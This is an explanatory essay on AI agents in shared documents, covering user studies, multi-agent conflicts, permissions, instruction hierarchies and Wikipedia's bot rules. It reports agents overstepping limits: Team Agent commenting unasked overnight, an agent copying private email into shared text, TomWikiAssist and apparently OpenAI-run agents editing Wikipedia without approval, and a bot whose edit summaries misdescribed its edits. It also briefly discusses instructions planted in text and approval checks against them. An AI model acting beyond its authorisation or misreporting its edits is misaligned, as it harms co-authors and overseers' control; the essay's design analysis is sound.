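Lehmann and colleagues found that deciding what to do with an agent's suggestions became a new kind of "action item" for the whole team. People took about two minutes on average to accept a reply to their own comment, but about an hour to accept a reply to a colleague's. A few long delays, including one of almost 23 hours, raise the second average. Such delays are normal when people work at different times, but a suggestion can become outdated before anyone accepts it.

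Some writers used agents to make it easier to work at different times. One had an agent summarise the document whenever the last person left, so he could catch up when he returned. Another asked an agent to write something that fitted with her partner's section. A third created a "praiser" for encouragement while his partner was away.

The teams rarely discussed suggestions in the comments. Of 90 threads that Lehmann and colleagues classified, 57 consisted of one request and one agent reply. Only six involved other team members as well as an agent. Most teams also talked in chat programs or on calls, so a later reader may find an accepted suggestion but not the reasons for accepting it.

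Participants complained most that the agents wrote too much. The agents left too many comments, the comments were too long, and some included phrases such as "Sure, here's a draft", which ended up in the text. One participant felt she was interacting more with the agents than with her partner, even though she and her partner were on a video call. Another expected arguments if one person turned off an automatic task that a colleague found useful.

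Seven of the 30 participants did not feel in control of the text, even though no agent could edit it. They may have felt overwhelmed by comments, or disliked a co-author accepting suggestions in their passages. The study can't show whether the agents were the cause, because it did not include the same question about writing in an ordinary shared editor.

### How much of a request should colleagues see?

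In the prototype, co-authors can see each other's requests to agents and the results. *Show Me Your Prompts!* (Joshi and Yeh, 2026) tested whether writers want this. Eight pairs of people who knew each other wrote short persuasive essays with GPT-5.4 Mini, a newer model, and requested help through comments. Each pair tried four versions of the editor, which differed in how much information they showed a writer's partner.

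| What the partner sees | "I could understand my partner's thinking" (median, out of 7) | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the new text | 2 | 4 |
| A label, "Generated by AI" | 3 | 3 |
| The request and the original text, once the writer accepts the result | 6 | 1 |
| The request as the writer types it, and everything after | 7 | 2 |

Every participant ranked the third version first or second. They said that seeing the request helped them follow their partner's ideas, learn new ways of asking and check the AI's work. The label alone could make things worse because, as one participant pointed out, it gives readers a reason to distrust a passage but not the information they need to judge it.

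Half the participants also said they felt uncomfortable sharing their requests. Some worried that a short request would look lazy, and five said they might feel less comfortable sharing with a supervisor or someone else in a position of power. Joshi and Yeh call this the "privacy of prompting" and compare it to the privacy many people want while drafting. Showing the request only after the writer accepts the result gives them time to correct it first.

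The experiment may exaggerate how much co-authors want to know. One partner had to watch while the other wrote, so the observer had little to look at in a version that showed nothing. In ordinary work, Ruth wouldn't watch Tomasz type on Thursday evening, but she would still want to see his request on Friday.

### Manual control

Lehmann and colleagues found that participants clearly preferred to start agents by hand. They liked to choose which passage an agent worked on and when, and several didn't trust an agent to work while they were away. One said he "really hated the idea of it doing stuff when I was not there". Only two wanted agents to take more initiative.

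Some of this preference may come from the prototype. It didn't show when automatic tasks were running, and one participant took a while to discover that a task had produced results. According to the software's description, the trigger for joint editing required more than two people to have typed, so it could never have worked for a pair. The prototype also used GPT-4o mini, a small model chosen partly for its speed and now well out of date. One team found its output worse than ChatGPT's. A better model might leave fewer pointless comments, and people might then be happier to let it run on its own.

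The study had other limits. Most participants were students or academics, who may be unusually protective of their wording. A week is a short time for a team to develop habits. Every team used the same prototype, so the study can't show how they would have worked with agents that edited the text directly or appeared in a private chat panel.

#### Team Agent at Google

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test of stronger agents. It studies Team Agent, which more than 20 teams at one large technology company used over five months. The agent worked mainly in team chats, but also in shared documents and bug trackers. Each team had its own copy with its own memory. People could tag it with a request, and it could also act without being asked.

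The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026. Several complained that the agent their team shared did work in documents that nobody had asked for. One said the agent had treated differences between versions of a document as errors and left many comments overnight, so developers lost part of the morning to notifications. The agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. These mistakes come from not understanding how a team works, and a model that writes better sentences could still make them.

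The agent could also weaken cooperation between people. When it reacted to a request for help in a chat, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with the problem and said nothing. Something similar could happen in a comment thread if an agent's reply to Ines made her question look answered.

But the agent also did some of its most useful work on its own initiative. It found a fault in a way that one participant thought no person would have tried. Some interviewees wanted it to remind colleagues about unfinished tasks or to challenge them more. Others said that it should earn its independence as a junior employee does, by first doing easy work well. They would give the agent more freedom as it proved reliable, rather than always keeping manual control.

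Participants who had helped decide to adopt the agent were more forgiving of its mistakes than one who felt it had been "thrust upon us". Another participant objected to its private messages and couldn't remember the team agreeing to them. Teams had to list the people the agent could message, but an administrator could set up that list without everyone understanding what it allowed. In Lehmann and colleagues' study, each writer could create a personal agent, which may be one reason participants felt so attached to their agents.

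Qadri and colleagues relied on what people said about their experience with the agent and did not measure its effect on their work. The interviewees worked at a company where employees are used to trying new AI. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, although separate researchers ran and analysed the interviews. The researchers also sought out people with positive and negative views, so the interviews can't show how common either view was.

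#### Other evidence from 2026

An experiment with people writing alone found a similar mix of benefits and drawbacks. *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (Yin, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of an editor with 48 participants. One made suggestions only on request, another made them unasked while people wrote, and the third did the same but showed the agent's cursor. Unasked suggestions made people feel more efficient but distracted them and fitted the context less well. The cursor made the agent's intentions clearer, but some participants felt watched.

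*DocuTeam* (2026) makes a case for less manual control. In its prototype, several agents follow one person's document and discuss it as it changes, which reduced the need to keep explaining the context to them. That person can ignore the discussion without affecting anyone else, but in a team it would also reach people who hadn't wanted it.

None of these studies compared manual control with automatic triggers by giving writing teams the same strong agent in both conditions. So the newer evidence supports caution about agents that comment unasked across a shared document, but it doesn't confirm that teams will always want to start agents by hand.

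Preferences also don't show which arrangement produces better work. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions in which software played both the human team members and the agents. Adding collaborators could lower performance when nothing coordinated them. Performance improved, most clearly in teams of three, when teams had a shared memory and a designated member had to approve certain actions. Real teams might gain less because people, unlike simulated team members, get tired of approving things. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) cites a field experiment with 388 employees at Gap Inc., in which a procedure for drafting together with AI in real time was associated with lower document quality.

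Some teams using Team Agent had already found a compromise. One treated it like a new employee and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. Ruth, Tomasz and Ines could do something similar by letting an agent check references after every save but comment on their findings only when the chapter's author asks.

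## Several agents in one document: whose instructions count and who answers for an edit

A team can agree on how to use one shared agent, but co-authors may each bring their own. Suppose that a week before the deadline, Tomasz tells his agent to cut the results chapter to two pages. The same afternoon, Ruth tells hers to add evidence for every claim in the chapter, and neither has told the other. Both have editor rights, and both requests are reasonable. Ruth's agent can read her mailbox and a file of test scores from the eleven schools, while Tomasz's can read his mailbox and last year's reports.

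Amazon designed Quick Docs for documents that several people and agents write together. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced the editor at the end of November 2026 in a notice that Releasebot's *Amazon Quicksight Updates & Release Notes* reproduces. Reviewers can ask either Amazon's Quick assistant or a specialist agent, such as a legal reviewer, to check a document and suggest edits. If they mention Quick in a comment, it acts on the feedback and replies in the thread. Amazon says 150,000 of its employees use the underlying technology each month, according to Engadget's *Amazon's AI workspace launches docs, sheets and slides apps*. Customers can try the editor only from December, and only if AWS accepts them, so this account of its features still relies on Amazon's claims about a preview.

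### Private sources in a shared text

Ruth's agent normally has no more access than she does. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026) describes two checks on reading. When Quick searches, it uses its own copy of each file's access list to skip forbidden files quickly. Before it answers, it also checks with Google Drive that the person still has access, because the copy may be out of date. If the charity removed Ruth from a folder at noon, the second check should stop her agent from using the files in it at one o'clock, even if the copied list still includes her.

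These checks cover what Ruth's agent may read, but not who will read what it writes. Suppose a head teacher has told Ruth by email that scores at Hillside School fell because two teachers were on long-term sick leave. Ruth's agent, looking for evidence, adds this to the chapter. Ruth was allowed to read the email and edit the report, so the agent broke neither rule. But Tomasz and Ines can now read about the sick leave, and soon the foundation will too.

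Under a stricter rule, the agent could copy from a source without asking only if everyone who can read the document could already read that source. If a sentence combines two sources, everyone who can read the document would need access to both. The readers of the grant report are Ruth, Tomasz, Ines and, later, the foundation.

| What Ruth's agent finds | Who can already read it | May the agent copy it without asking? |
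|---|---|---|
| The charity's published annual review | Everyone | Yes |
| The file of test scores | Ruth and Tomasz | No |
| The head teacher's email | Ruth | No |

The report is meant to tell the foundation things it doesn't know, so following this rule literally would make it almost impossible to write. Somebody has to be able to approve sharing the material. The agent could show Ruth the new sentence, name the email it came from, and ask whether she wants others to read it. She can judge this better than software can, because she knows why the head teacher wrote to her.

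The second agent makes a leak harder to contain. Once the sentence is in the chapter, Tomasz's agent can read it without breaking any access rule. It might then use the sentence in the summary or in an email Tomasz has asked it to draft. Those copies remain even if Ruth deletes the sentence from the chapter on Friday. Leaving out the details doesn't always prevent a leak. A link to a source called "Staff illness at Hillside" reveals the main point even to people who can't open it.

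Quick Docs is supposed to draw on private context. Exame's *A planilha que se atualiza sozinha* (2026) reports that each employee brings to a document what Quick has stored about their projects, conversations and earlier decisions. In an example in El Dia's *Amazon desafía a Microsoft y Google con sus propias herramientas de oficina*, a sales manager's agent revises a presentation using a client's email, while a finance colleague has prices from a chat added to a spreadsheet. This saves the team from searching through messages, but it can also show the whole team something the client meant for one person.

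For a different product, Quick's extension for Microsoft Word, AWS's *Word extension preview guide* makes users responsible for keeping company information safe and warns that the AI can take inaccurate actions in the document. That division of responsibility is reasonable if users see each sentence and its origin before their colleagues do, but they may not when the AI edits the document directly.

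Sharing a single agent raises the same problem in another form. PromptQL's *Google Docs for AI Agents* (2026) describes the company's own product, a bot that a team uses together in one thread. The bot acts with the permissions of whoever asks. PromptQL says it enforces these permissions outside the language model, so they don't depend on the model following instructions. It also says that everyone in the thread sees the same work. It is hard to keep both promises when people have different permissions. If the bot uses Ruth's private files to answer her question, either Tomasz sees an answer he couldn't have obtained himself, or he and Ruth no longer see the same thread.

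### Opposite orders

Suppose both agents edit the text directly and run every five minutes overnight. Ruth's agent adds a sentence of evidence. Tomasz's agent finds the chapter too long and removes the sentence. Ruth's agent then finds a claim without evidence and adds the sentence again. In twelve hours, each agent could run 144 times. Methods for merging simultaneous edits don't prevent this, because these edits arrive one after the other and each is a valid change to the current text.

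Suggested edits would prevent the loop, and AWS says Quick's own proposals in a draft work this way. But in the morning Ruth and Tomasz would find one set of suggestions to lengthen the chapter and another to shorten it.

The two requests may not conflict. Moving the results for each school to an appendix could leave two pages in the chapter and still provide evidence for every claim. But each agent has only its own user's request, so neither has a reason to propose this. If both requests were visible in the document, a person or an agent could notice that an appendix would satisfy both.

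#### Two published orders of authority

Companies that develop language models have published rules for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the core of the spec is the chain of command, which assigns every instruction a level of authority and gives priority to the higher level. Since September 2025, the levels have been root, system, developer, user and guideline, from highest to lowest, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation. A developer is a company or person who builds a product on the model, and guidelines are defaults that the other levels can change. OpenAI last updated the Model Spec in August 2026, and its summary of that update mentions no change to the order.

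Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it uses in training Claude. "Principals" are those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators (who build products on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though not strictly, because operators can't remove certain protections that users have. Another AI system can also be a user.

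The table compares the constitution with the edition of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October of that year.

| Question | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Is text in a document an order? | Not by default, though someone with authority can give it some | No, it is information |
| Is a message from another agent an order? | Not by default, if it arrives as the output of a tool | Only if that agent is one of Claude's principals |
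| Which of two users prevails? | At the same level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one | It depends on what the operator has said about each user's authority |

Under both documents, when two people use separate agents, each agent should follow its own user. That rule is clear, but it doesn't help the team, because Tomasz's agent should then shorten the chapter while Ruth's should add evidence. The overnight loop could therefore happen even though both agents respected the order of authority.

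Other parts of the Model Spec might interrupt it. Since September 2025 they have included principles for agents that act on their own. Under these principles, an agent should stay within a scope agreed with its user, prefer reversible actions and cause as little disruption as possible. It could reasonably stop and report to its user when a sentence it deleted comes back. But Tomasz and his agent agree on that scope without Ruth, who wrote the chapter.

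If Ruth and Tomasz share one agent, both are its users. The Model Spec's rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one makes sense for one person, who may change their mind. For two people, it means the agent shortens the chapter if Tomasz wrote last and lengthens it if Ruth did.

The constitution comes closer to their situation, since it allows for several users with authority over different things, such as one in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its resources. Ruth and Tomasz could divide the report that way, with Tomasz deciding the length and Ruth deciding the claims. But the constitution relies on the operator to tell Claude about such a division, and here the operator is the company that makes the editor, which doesn't know who does what at the charity. A product could let teams write down their own division and pass it to the agent. Without a stated division,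 the constitution gives neither of two equal editors priority, and Claude has to use its judgement.

A protocol such as MPAC, which would send disputed contract clauses to human lawyers, avoids this by specifying who decides. Similarly, the agent editing the grant report should by default make the changes that both requests allow and ask Ruth and Tomasz about the rest.

### Comments and notes that look like orders

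Ruth now leaves a comment beside a paragraph: "Please keep the figures for each school." Tomasz's agent reads it. Under both documents, her comment is information to this agent, but the agent should still consider it. The comment shows that a co-author objects to a cut, which Tomasz would probably want to know before his agent makes it. The agent could shorten other paragraphs and tell him that the chapter is still a quarter of a page too long because Ruth wants to keep the figures.

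Tomasz can also give the comments authority by telling his agent to work through them. The agent then has to decide which text he meant. He probably meant requests from Ruth and Ines, but not every sentence in an old email that Ines pasted into a thread.

In October 2025, OpenAI added to the Model Spec that a model may sometimes treat a tool's output, such as the contents of a file it has opened, as having implicit authority, provided this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. A note at the top of the report asking for British spelling would qualify, because Tomasz would expect any editor to follow it, but a note asking for the deletion of the budget chapter would not.

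A note such as "Don't change figures in this chapter without asking Ruth" lies between these cases. Tomasz may never have thought about it. But the note only restricts the agent, so following it by mistake leads to no more than an unnecessary question or a slightly longer chapter. Following a mistaken request to delete or send something can do much more harm. An agent can therefore follow restrictions in a shared document more readily than requests, even when neither has formal authority.

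Messages between agents need similar care. Suppose Ruth's agent replies in the thread, "Ruth has agreed to the cut." Under the constitution, if an agent lacks the authority to give an approval itself, its message counts only as a report of one. Claude should check such a report when the action would be harmful or hard to reverse. Here, Tomasz could check by sending Ruth a one-line message.

Outsiders can also plant instructions in text that an agent will read, so developers add safeguards that don't depend on the agent's judgement. In October 2026, AWS introduced "smart approvals" for Quick. When an action would otherwise need the user's approval, a separate model compares it with what the user asked for. The model approves routine actions and refers others to the user, including deletions, permission changes, transfers of content outside the organisation and anything beyond the request.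 Each automatic approval covers one exact action. If the review fails or takes too long, the user decides.

AWS turns smart approvals on by default, and its examples of what agents do are sending email, updating records and creating tickets. If the same review covered edits to a report, it should have flagged the removal of Ines's sentence about unspent money, because that edit was a deletion and fell outside the request. It would protect Ruth less, because removing her evidence is a way of doing what Tomasz asked for, and the question about the deletion would go to him.

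Personal settings create a similar gap. AWS's *Amazon Quick announces autonomous agents, multi-dataset analytics, and redesigned activity feed* (2026) says users can choose how freely an agent works, from approving each step to giving it a broad goal. Ruth might choose the strictest level for her agent, but her chapter's only protection from Tomasz's agent would be the level he chose for it.

### When agents read each other's work

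One agent's comment may prompt another to reply. Suppose *k* agents each leave *c* comments, and every agent replies once to each comment by another. The document then has *kc* comments and *kc*(*k* − 1) replies, or *k*²*c* messages in total. If each agent leaves 20 comments and each message takes 15 seconds to read, reading them all takes 20 minutes with two agents and 125 minutes with five.

| Agents | Messages | Time for one person to read them |
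|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 80 | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 180 | 45 minutes |
| 5 | 500 | 2 hours 5 minutes |

The calculation covers only one round of replies, but agents can keep replying, even when nobody is at a desk. According to AWS's *Amazon Quick adds always-on agents, a sharper feed, and enterprise controls* (2026), Quick's scheduled and monitoring agents run in the cloud when the user's laptop is closed. A limit on the number of replies would keep threads short. Another option is to let an agent reply to another agent only when a person asks it to.

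Errors that pass from one agent to another are worse than long, tedious threads. Suppose Tomasz's agent again turns Ruth's count into "Reading scores rose across the participating schools". Ruth's agent then looks for evidence and finds seven schools with higher scores. It adds two of them as examples, with a link to the file. The examples are accurate and the link works, but the claim is still false, and it now looks better supported than Ruth's original sentence did. If Tomasz's agent writes the summary next, it may repeat the claim because of that evidence.

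A final check by another agent may not help. Suppose two of the 40 claims in a report are false. An agent that compares each claim with the original data and catches 80% of errors leaves 0.4 false claims on average. An agent that only compares passages within the report may leave both, because the chapter and the summary agree. Agreement between agents is weak evidence when one has read the other's work. Systems such as S-Bus, which record what each agent has read, could help a reviewer tell whether a second opinion was independent.

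AWS describes a partial answer to repeated suggestions in a statement to ITPro's *AWS Quick*. It says Quick tracks what a team has already decided, using each file's record of changes and a map of related projects and decisions, so that it can offer new recommendations when employees ask for them. This could spare Ruth and Tomasz the same suggestion every morning. But Tomasz might reject "Scores fell or stayed the same in four schools" only because the chapter is too long, and Ruth would still want to see that suggestion when she works on the evidence. The record should therefore include who rejected a suggestion and why.

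Ink & Switch observe that suggested edits in Google Docs can be too noisy to review easily, and that readers often lack a quick overview of what has changed. They experimented with marking additions and deletions in the margin, and suggest showing a summary alongside the details. Two agents editing one chapter make both problems worse, since a reader also has to work out which changes belong to the same request.

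### Whose name goes on an edit

On Friday Ruth finds the sentence about all the participating schools and wants to know where it came from. What she learns depends on how the editor records the change.

| Entry in the history | What Ruth learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Tomasz | Whom to ask | Whether he or an agent wrote it |
| Writing agent | Software wrote it | Who started the agent, and why |
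| Writing agent, for Tomasz, "cut to two pages", with a link to last year's report | Whom to ask, what he wanted and what to check | Whether he read the sentence, and whether the source supports it |

Recording the edit under Tomasz's name ensures that a person is always responsible for it. He chose to start the agent, and he shouldn't be able to disown the result. But the entry doesn't show that an agent made the change, which Ruth would want to know because she would otherwise assume that Tomasz had read the sentence first.

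She gets that warning when the change appears under the agent's own name. The name is less useful for finding the person who can explain the change, especially if everyone on the team uses the same assistant. It can also encourage people to treat mistakes as nobody's fault.

Ruth can answer most of her questions from a full record of the requester, the request and the source. But Joshi and Yeh found that some writers are uncomfortable showing their requests. Ruth may also be unable to open the source. If the link leads to Tomasz's mailbox, she can see that evidence exists but can't check it. The editor could tell her this and offer to ask Tomasz for the relevant sentence.

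AWS says that each change in Quick Docs shows who made it and where the information came from. If "who" means only Quick, and Tomasz and Ines both use it, Ruth won't know which of them to ask about an edit. Quick also has its own cursor, but Ruth can't use that to trace an edit the next day. The linked source is more useful to her. menow.fr's *AWS Quick Docs* points out that it shows a reviewer which passage to check. The article adds that when a sales figure changes, the total and the sentence that comments on the figure may also need changing. A link beside the new figure won't show that the old comment is now wrong.

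A sentence is harder to label when several contributors have worked on it. Ruth's agent might write a sentence, Tomasz's agent might shorten it, and Ruth might then correct one word. A history that names only the latest contributor would attribute the whole sentence to her. If the editor kept the labels that selective undo needs, it could also show that Tomasz's agent had removed the word "seven".

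Companies also keep records that an administrator could use to investigate a problem, such as a leak of the head teacher's email. Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president responsible for agents, says that Quick records who acted, what data they touched, where it went and whether company policy allowed it, as SiliconANGLE reports. AWS also logs the reviews made by smart approvals in CloudTrail, its service for recording account activity. Ruth needs something shorter than these logs, shown beside the sentence. Knowing that policy allowed the edit would also make little difference to her, since policy allowed Tomasz to change anything in the report.

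Nobody can tell from a record alone who should answer for the edit. An agent can't usefully apologise to the foundation or lose its job, so people have to be responsible. The simplest rule is that whoever starts an agent answers for its changes, and anyone who accepts a change also answers for having checked it. By that rule, Tomasz is responsible if his agent edits Ruth's chapter directly. If the agent suggests the same sentence and Ruth accepts it, she shares the responsibility. All three colleagues answer to the foundation for the report they signed.

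menow.fr recommends starting with a limited, recurring report and naming one person to be responsible for validation. That would prevent Ruth and Tomasz from each assuming that the other had checked the chapter. For the results chapter, that person should be Ruth, even though Tomasz coordinates the report.

### One agent to coordinate the others

The charity could use a coordinating agent rather than let the two agents work independently. It would receive both requests, notice that they concern the same chapter, and arrange the work. It might propose the appendix, have Ruth's agent collect the evidence, and then have Tomasz's agent shorten the text. People would get one list of proposals with one explanation, without having to read a debate between agents.

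The experiments with several agents in a shared workspace give this idea limited support. Coordination helped the simulated teams in Kotalwar and colleagues' sessions, but it came from a shared memory and a member who could refuse certain actions, not from an agent that assigned tasks.

Pugachev's programming agents worked without a coordinator, each watching the shared document and adjusting to what the others had done. Working in parallel, they were up to 21% faster than a single agent on some tasks and up to 39% slower on others. Parallel agents would probably work better on separate chapters of a report than on the same paragraph. A coordinator would be most useful where the passages overlap, and might only add delay elsewhere.

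PromptQL's shared bot shows another advantage of having one central agent. When someone corrects an answer, the correction and its source can become an entry in a team wiki once somebody approves it, and later answers start from that entry. If Ruth recorded that scores had risen in seven of eleven schools, the bot could use the right figure the next time anyone asked. Separate agents with separate memories might repeat the mistake after she had corrected one of them.

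But a central agent can spread a mistake as widely as a correction. If it misreads "evidence for every claim" as "a source link after every sentence", every agent it directs may act on that misreading. It also needs access to a lot of information. A coordinator that can read both Ruth's and Tomasz's mailboxes could pass private material from one person to the other before any of it reached the report.

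Ruth would also lose an agent that works only on what she asked for, and so argues for evidence even when that makes the chapter longer. A coordinator that looks for a compromise might settle on a little evidence and two and a half pages, without showing either of them what they had given up. People may also prefer agents they created themselves, as some writers in Lehmann and colleagues' study did.

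A coordinator with fewer permissions would avoid much of this. It could have no right to edit, and could see the requests and the passages they concern, but no private files and nothing that only some of the co-authors can read. Ruth's agent would still search her files and ask her before using the head teacher's email, and Tomasz's agent would still look for cuts. When their proposals overlapped, the coordinator would hold both back and show Ruth and Tomasz the two requests, along with the option of an appendix. If the foundation doesn't accept appendices, the requests do conflict, and both agents should leave the disputed paragraphs alone until Ruth and Tomasz have chosen what to cut.

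## What Wikipedia's rules for automated editors show

Ruth, Tomasz and Ines would have to invent rules for their agents. Wikipedia's volunteers have been writing such rules since 2002, when programs first began to edit its pages. These programs, called bots, are mostly much simpler than a writing agent. They repair links or remove outdated notices, and many do the same small job thousands of times. But they also change text that other people wrote, usually with nobody watching.

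### How a bot gets permission

Each language edition of Wikipedia can set its own rules. The English edition's bot policy, as of May 2024, holds bots to a high standard because they can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can cause severe disruption. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes one bot that went through Wikipedia's approval process. In 2013 Wikipedia was moving the links between an article's language versions into a central database, Wikidata. That made the old links in the article text redundant, and Adam Shoreland, an employee of Wikimedia Deutschland, wanted a bot to remove them.

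A bot's page must name its operator, the person who has to repair any damage the bot does. The bot also needs its own account, usually with "bot" in the name, so that its edits don't look like the operator's. Shoreland, who edits as Addshore, called his bot Addbot.

The operator then asks for permission for a specific task, and must describe exactly what the bot will do and show that other editors want it done. Permission covers only that task, and a completely new one usually needs another request. Removing the links was the 32nd task Shoreland had proposed for Addbot.

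The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, decides on these requests, and other editors can comment. It typically allows a short trial first, while the operator checks the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes. An editor on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page said a trial was usually 50 or 100 edits (*Bot policy/Archive 23*, 2008). The group approved Addbot's task within two days.

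An approved bot should not normally make more than 20 edits a minute, and unless its task is urgent, it should run slowly enough for people to review its work. Editors can also place a marker on a page to keep bots away. Another marker shows that somebody is doing a major rewrite, although a bot may ignore it two hours after the last edit. Neither marker blocks a bot, and Wikipedia's policy only suggests that operators program their bots to look for them.

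If a bot misbehaves, editors should first try its stop button, which many bots have, and contact the operator. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can also block its account, and can do so immediately if the bot has no approval.

Two further rules are relevant to writing agents. A bot that edits on another user's instructions must publicly name that user, usually in the edit summary, a short note attached to each change. Unsupervised bots generally may not make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling, grammar or punctuation. A misspelling can be part of a quotation, for example, and according to the policy it is unfeasible to foresee every such exception. Changing "in seven of the eleven schools" to "across the participating schools" requires much more judgement than correcting a misspelled word.

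### Counting reverts

Even approved bots may work against each other. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) tried to measure this by counting reverts, which undo an edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. The study identified 1,549 bots across 13 language editions over roughly Wikipedia's first ten years. It detected reverts by computing a digital fingerprint of each version of an article and looking for later versions with the same fingerprint.

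| English Wikipedia, 2001–2010 | Bots reverting bots | People reverting people |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of reverts per editor | 105 | 3 |
| Reverts as a share of edits | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Pairs in which each had reverted the other | 46% | 9% |

As a share of edits, bots reverted each other much less often than people did. Their count in the first row is far higher because they edit far more, and Tsvetkova and colleagues warn that it doesn't mean bots fight more.

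Researchers concluded that Wikipedia bots had "sterile 'fights'" that could last for years. The bots often reverted each other's edits, typically about a month apart. The researchers thought this probably happened because the volunteers who ran the bots had no formal way to coordinate with other owners. They traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintained links between language editions, and believed it had ended after Wikidata took over those links.

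### What the bots were doing

Geiger and Halfaker doubted that these were fights. They collected 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another, from seven language editions between 2001 and 2016, and examined what the bots had changed and why.

In February 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of Wikipedia's article on relations between Japan and the United States. A redirect, which is a page that sends readers from an alternative title to the article, still pointed from an older title to the version without spaces, so a bot called Xqbot updated it within five hours. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and a bot called DarknessBot updated the redirect again. DarknessBot's edit counted as a revert because it restored the exact text that Xqbot had replaced. But both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and any disagreement was between the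 human editors over how to format the title.

A simple count of reverts would make Addbot look even worse. In 20 days in March 2013, it reverted 146,614 edits by other bots because it now had permission to remove the links they had added.

Geiger and Halfaker couldn't read every case, so they sorted the reverts by more than 60 patterns in the edit summaries and checked random samples. In articles, 95.8% of the reverts updated redirects or links between languages. They estimate that at most 4% were conflicts between bots over an article's content. When they counted only cases where the same two bots reverted each other more than once on a page within 180 days, the figure was about 0.5%.

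Geiger and Halfaker also found that 94% of the reverts in articles got no revert in return. This figure and the 46% in the earlier study measure different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues looked at each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at each pair on a single article. Two bots that update redirects may undo each other's work on different articles as people rename them, which would look like a long conflict in the earlier study's ten years of data.

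The reply has weaknesses too. Both researchers had edited Wikipedia for over ten years and worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, so they weren't neutral outsiders, though they published their data and code for others to check. Their data also include 2013, which the earlier study did not cover. About 41% of the reverts in English articles date from that year, when Addbot did its clean-up, so conflict may have made up a larger share of reverts in the first decade.

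#### Real conflicts between bots

Geiger and Halfaker did find some genuine conflicts. In July 2016 a fault in CyberBot II made it delete parts of references it was supposed to repair. Another bot, AnomieBOT, kept restoring them. The two reverted each other 41 times on one article in four days, and 396 times in total. Throughout, CyberBot II's edit summaries were "Rescuing 1 sources", because its developer had written that text for the intended repairs. An agent's description of its own edit can be wrong in the same way.

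In another case, editors decided to rename a category of video games. An administrator told one bot to move the articles but forgot to update the page that a second bot relied on, so the second bot moved them all back. This resembles the overnight loop between Ruth's and Tomasz's agents, except that here the people agreed and the conflict came from one bot's outdated instructions.

The most serious dispute involved Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematical topics. Its developer wanted the lists to include certain links that other bots removed under Wikipedia's guidelines. Dozens of editors argued for two months and wrote some 17,500 words before agreeing to keep separate lists. Most of that disagreement took place on discussion pages, so counting reverts would miss it.

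A count of reverts therefore doesn't measure disagreement. If Ruth's agent corrects a figure and later restores the old one because the school has withdrawn its correction, the history shows a revert but nobody disagrees. Ines strongly objected to the deletion of her sentence, but she couldn't reverse it, so the history shows no revert. A team that wants a warning sign should look for the same passage changing back and forth within a short time and ask the people involved what they wanted.

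### Language models and agent accounts

The older bots mostly maintained pages, while language models can write whole articles. In August 2025 the English edition's editors adopted a policy that lets them nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, without the usual long discussion. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that an earlier guideline forbade only new articles that AI had written from scratch. A stricter guideline replaced it on 20 March 2026, after a discussion among more than 40 editors. Under the new guideline, according to Gizmodo, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited".

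There are two exceptions. Editors may use a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another language edition if they know that language well enough to check the result, as Ta Nea's *«Με ανέκριναν!» Κραυγή διαμαρτυρίας από AI agent* (2026) explains. Under the first exception, Ruth could ask for suggestions on her own chapter, but Tomasz couldn't have an agent rewrite it.

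The rule is harder to enforce than the one on bots, because an edit doesn't show who or what wrote the words. Ta Nea reports that, under the guideline, reviewers should not punish people just because their style resembles AI, and should instead check whether the text follows Wikipedia's content rules. Since 24 September 2026, the English edition has also warned people when they paste text that contains hidden data from a major chatbot, but the warning doesn't appear if they retype the text.

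#### The case of TomWikiAssist

Editors had blocked an AI agent before the new guideline took effect. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) describes TomWikiAssist, an agent run by Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. It researched and wrote articles on subjects such as Constitutional AI, a method for training language models. Its user page disclosed that it used AI, and volunteers at first accepted some of its changes.

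Around 6 March 2026, an editor flagged one article as probable machine output. When questioned, the agent acknowledged that it had not applied for approval as a bot, and said that it had chosen the topics itself and that no person had reviewed each edit beforehand. An administrator then blocked the account. The agent complained about the block on its own blog on 12 March, so Ta Nea is wrong to present it as the first use of the guideline of 20 March. The rule requiring approval for automated editing was enough to justify the block.

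This agent was easy to deal with because it had a named operator and answered questions. On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported edits by other agents, which it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying the edits were not on pages visible to general readers. Nobody had approved the edits, and the foundation identified them through its own investigation. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

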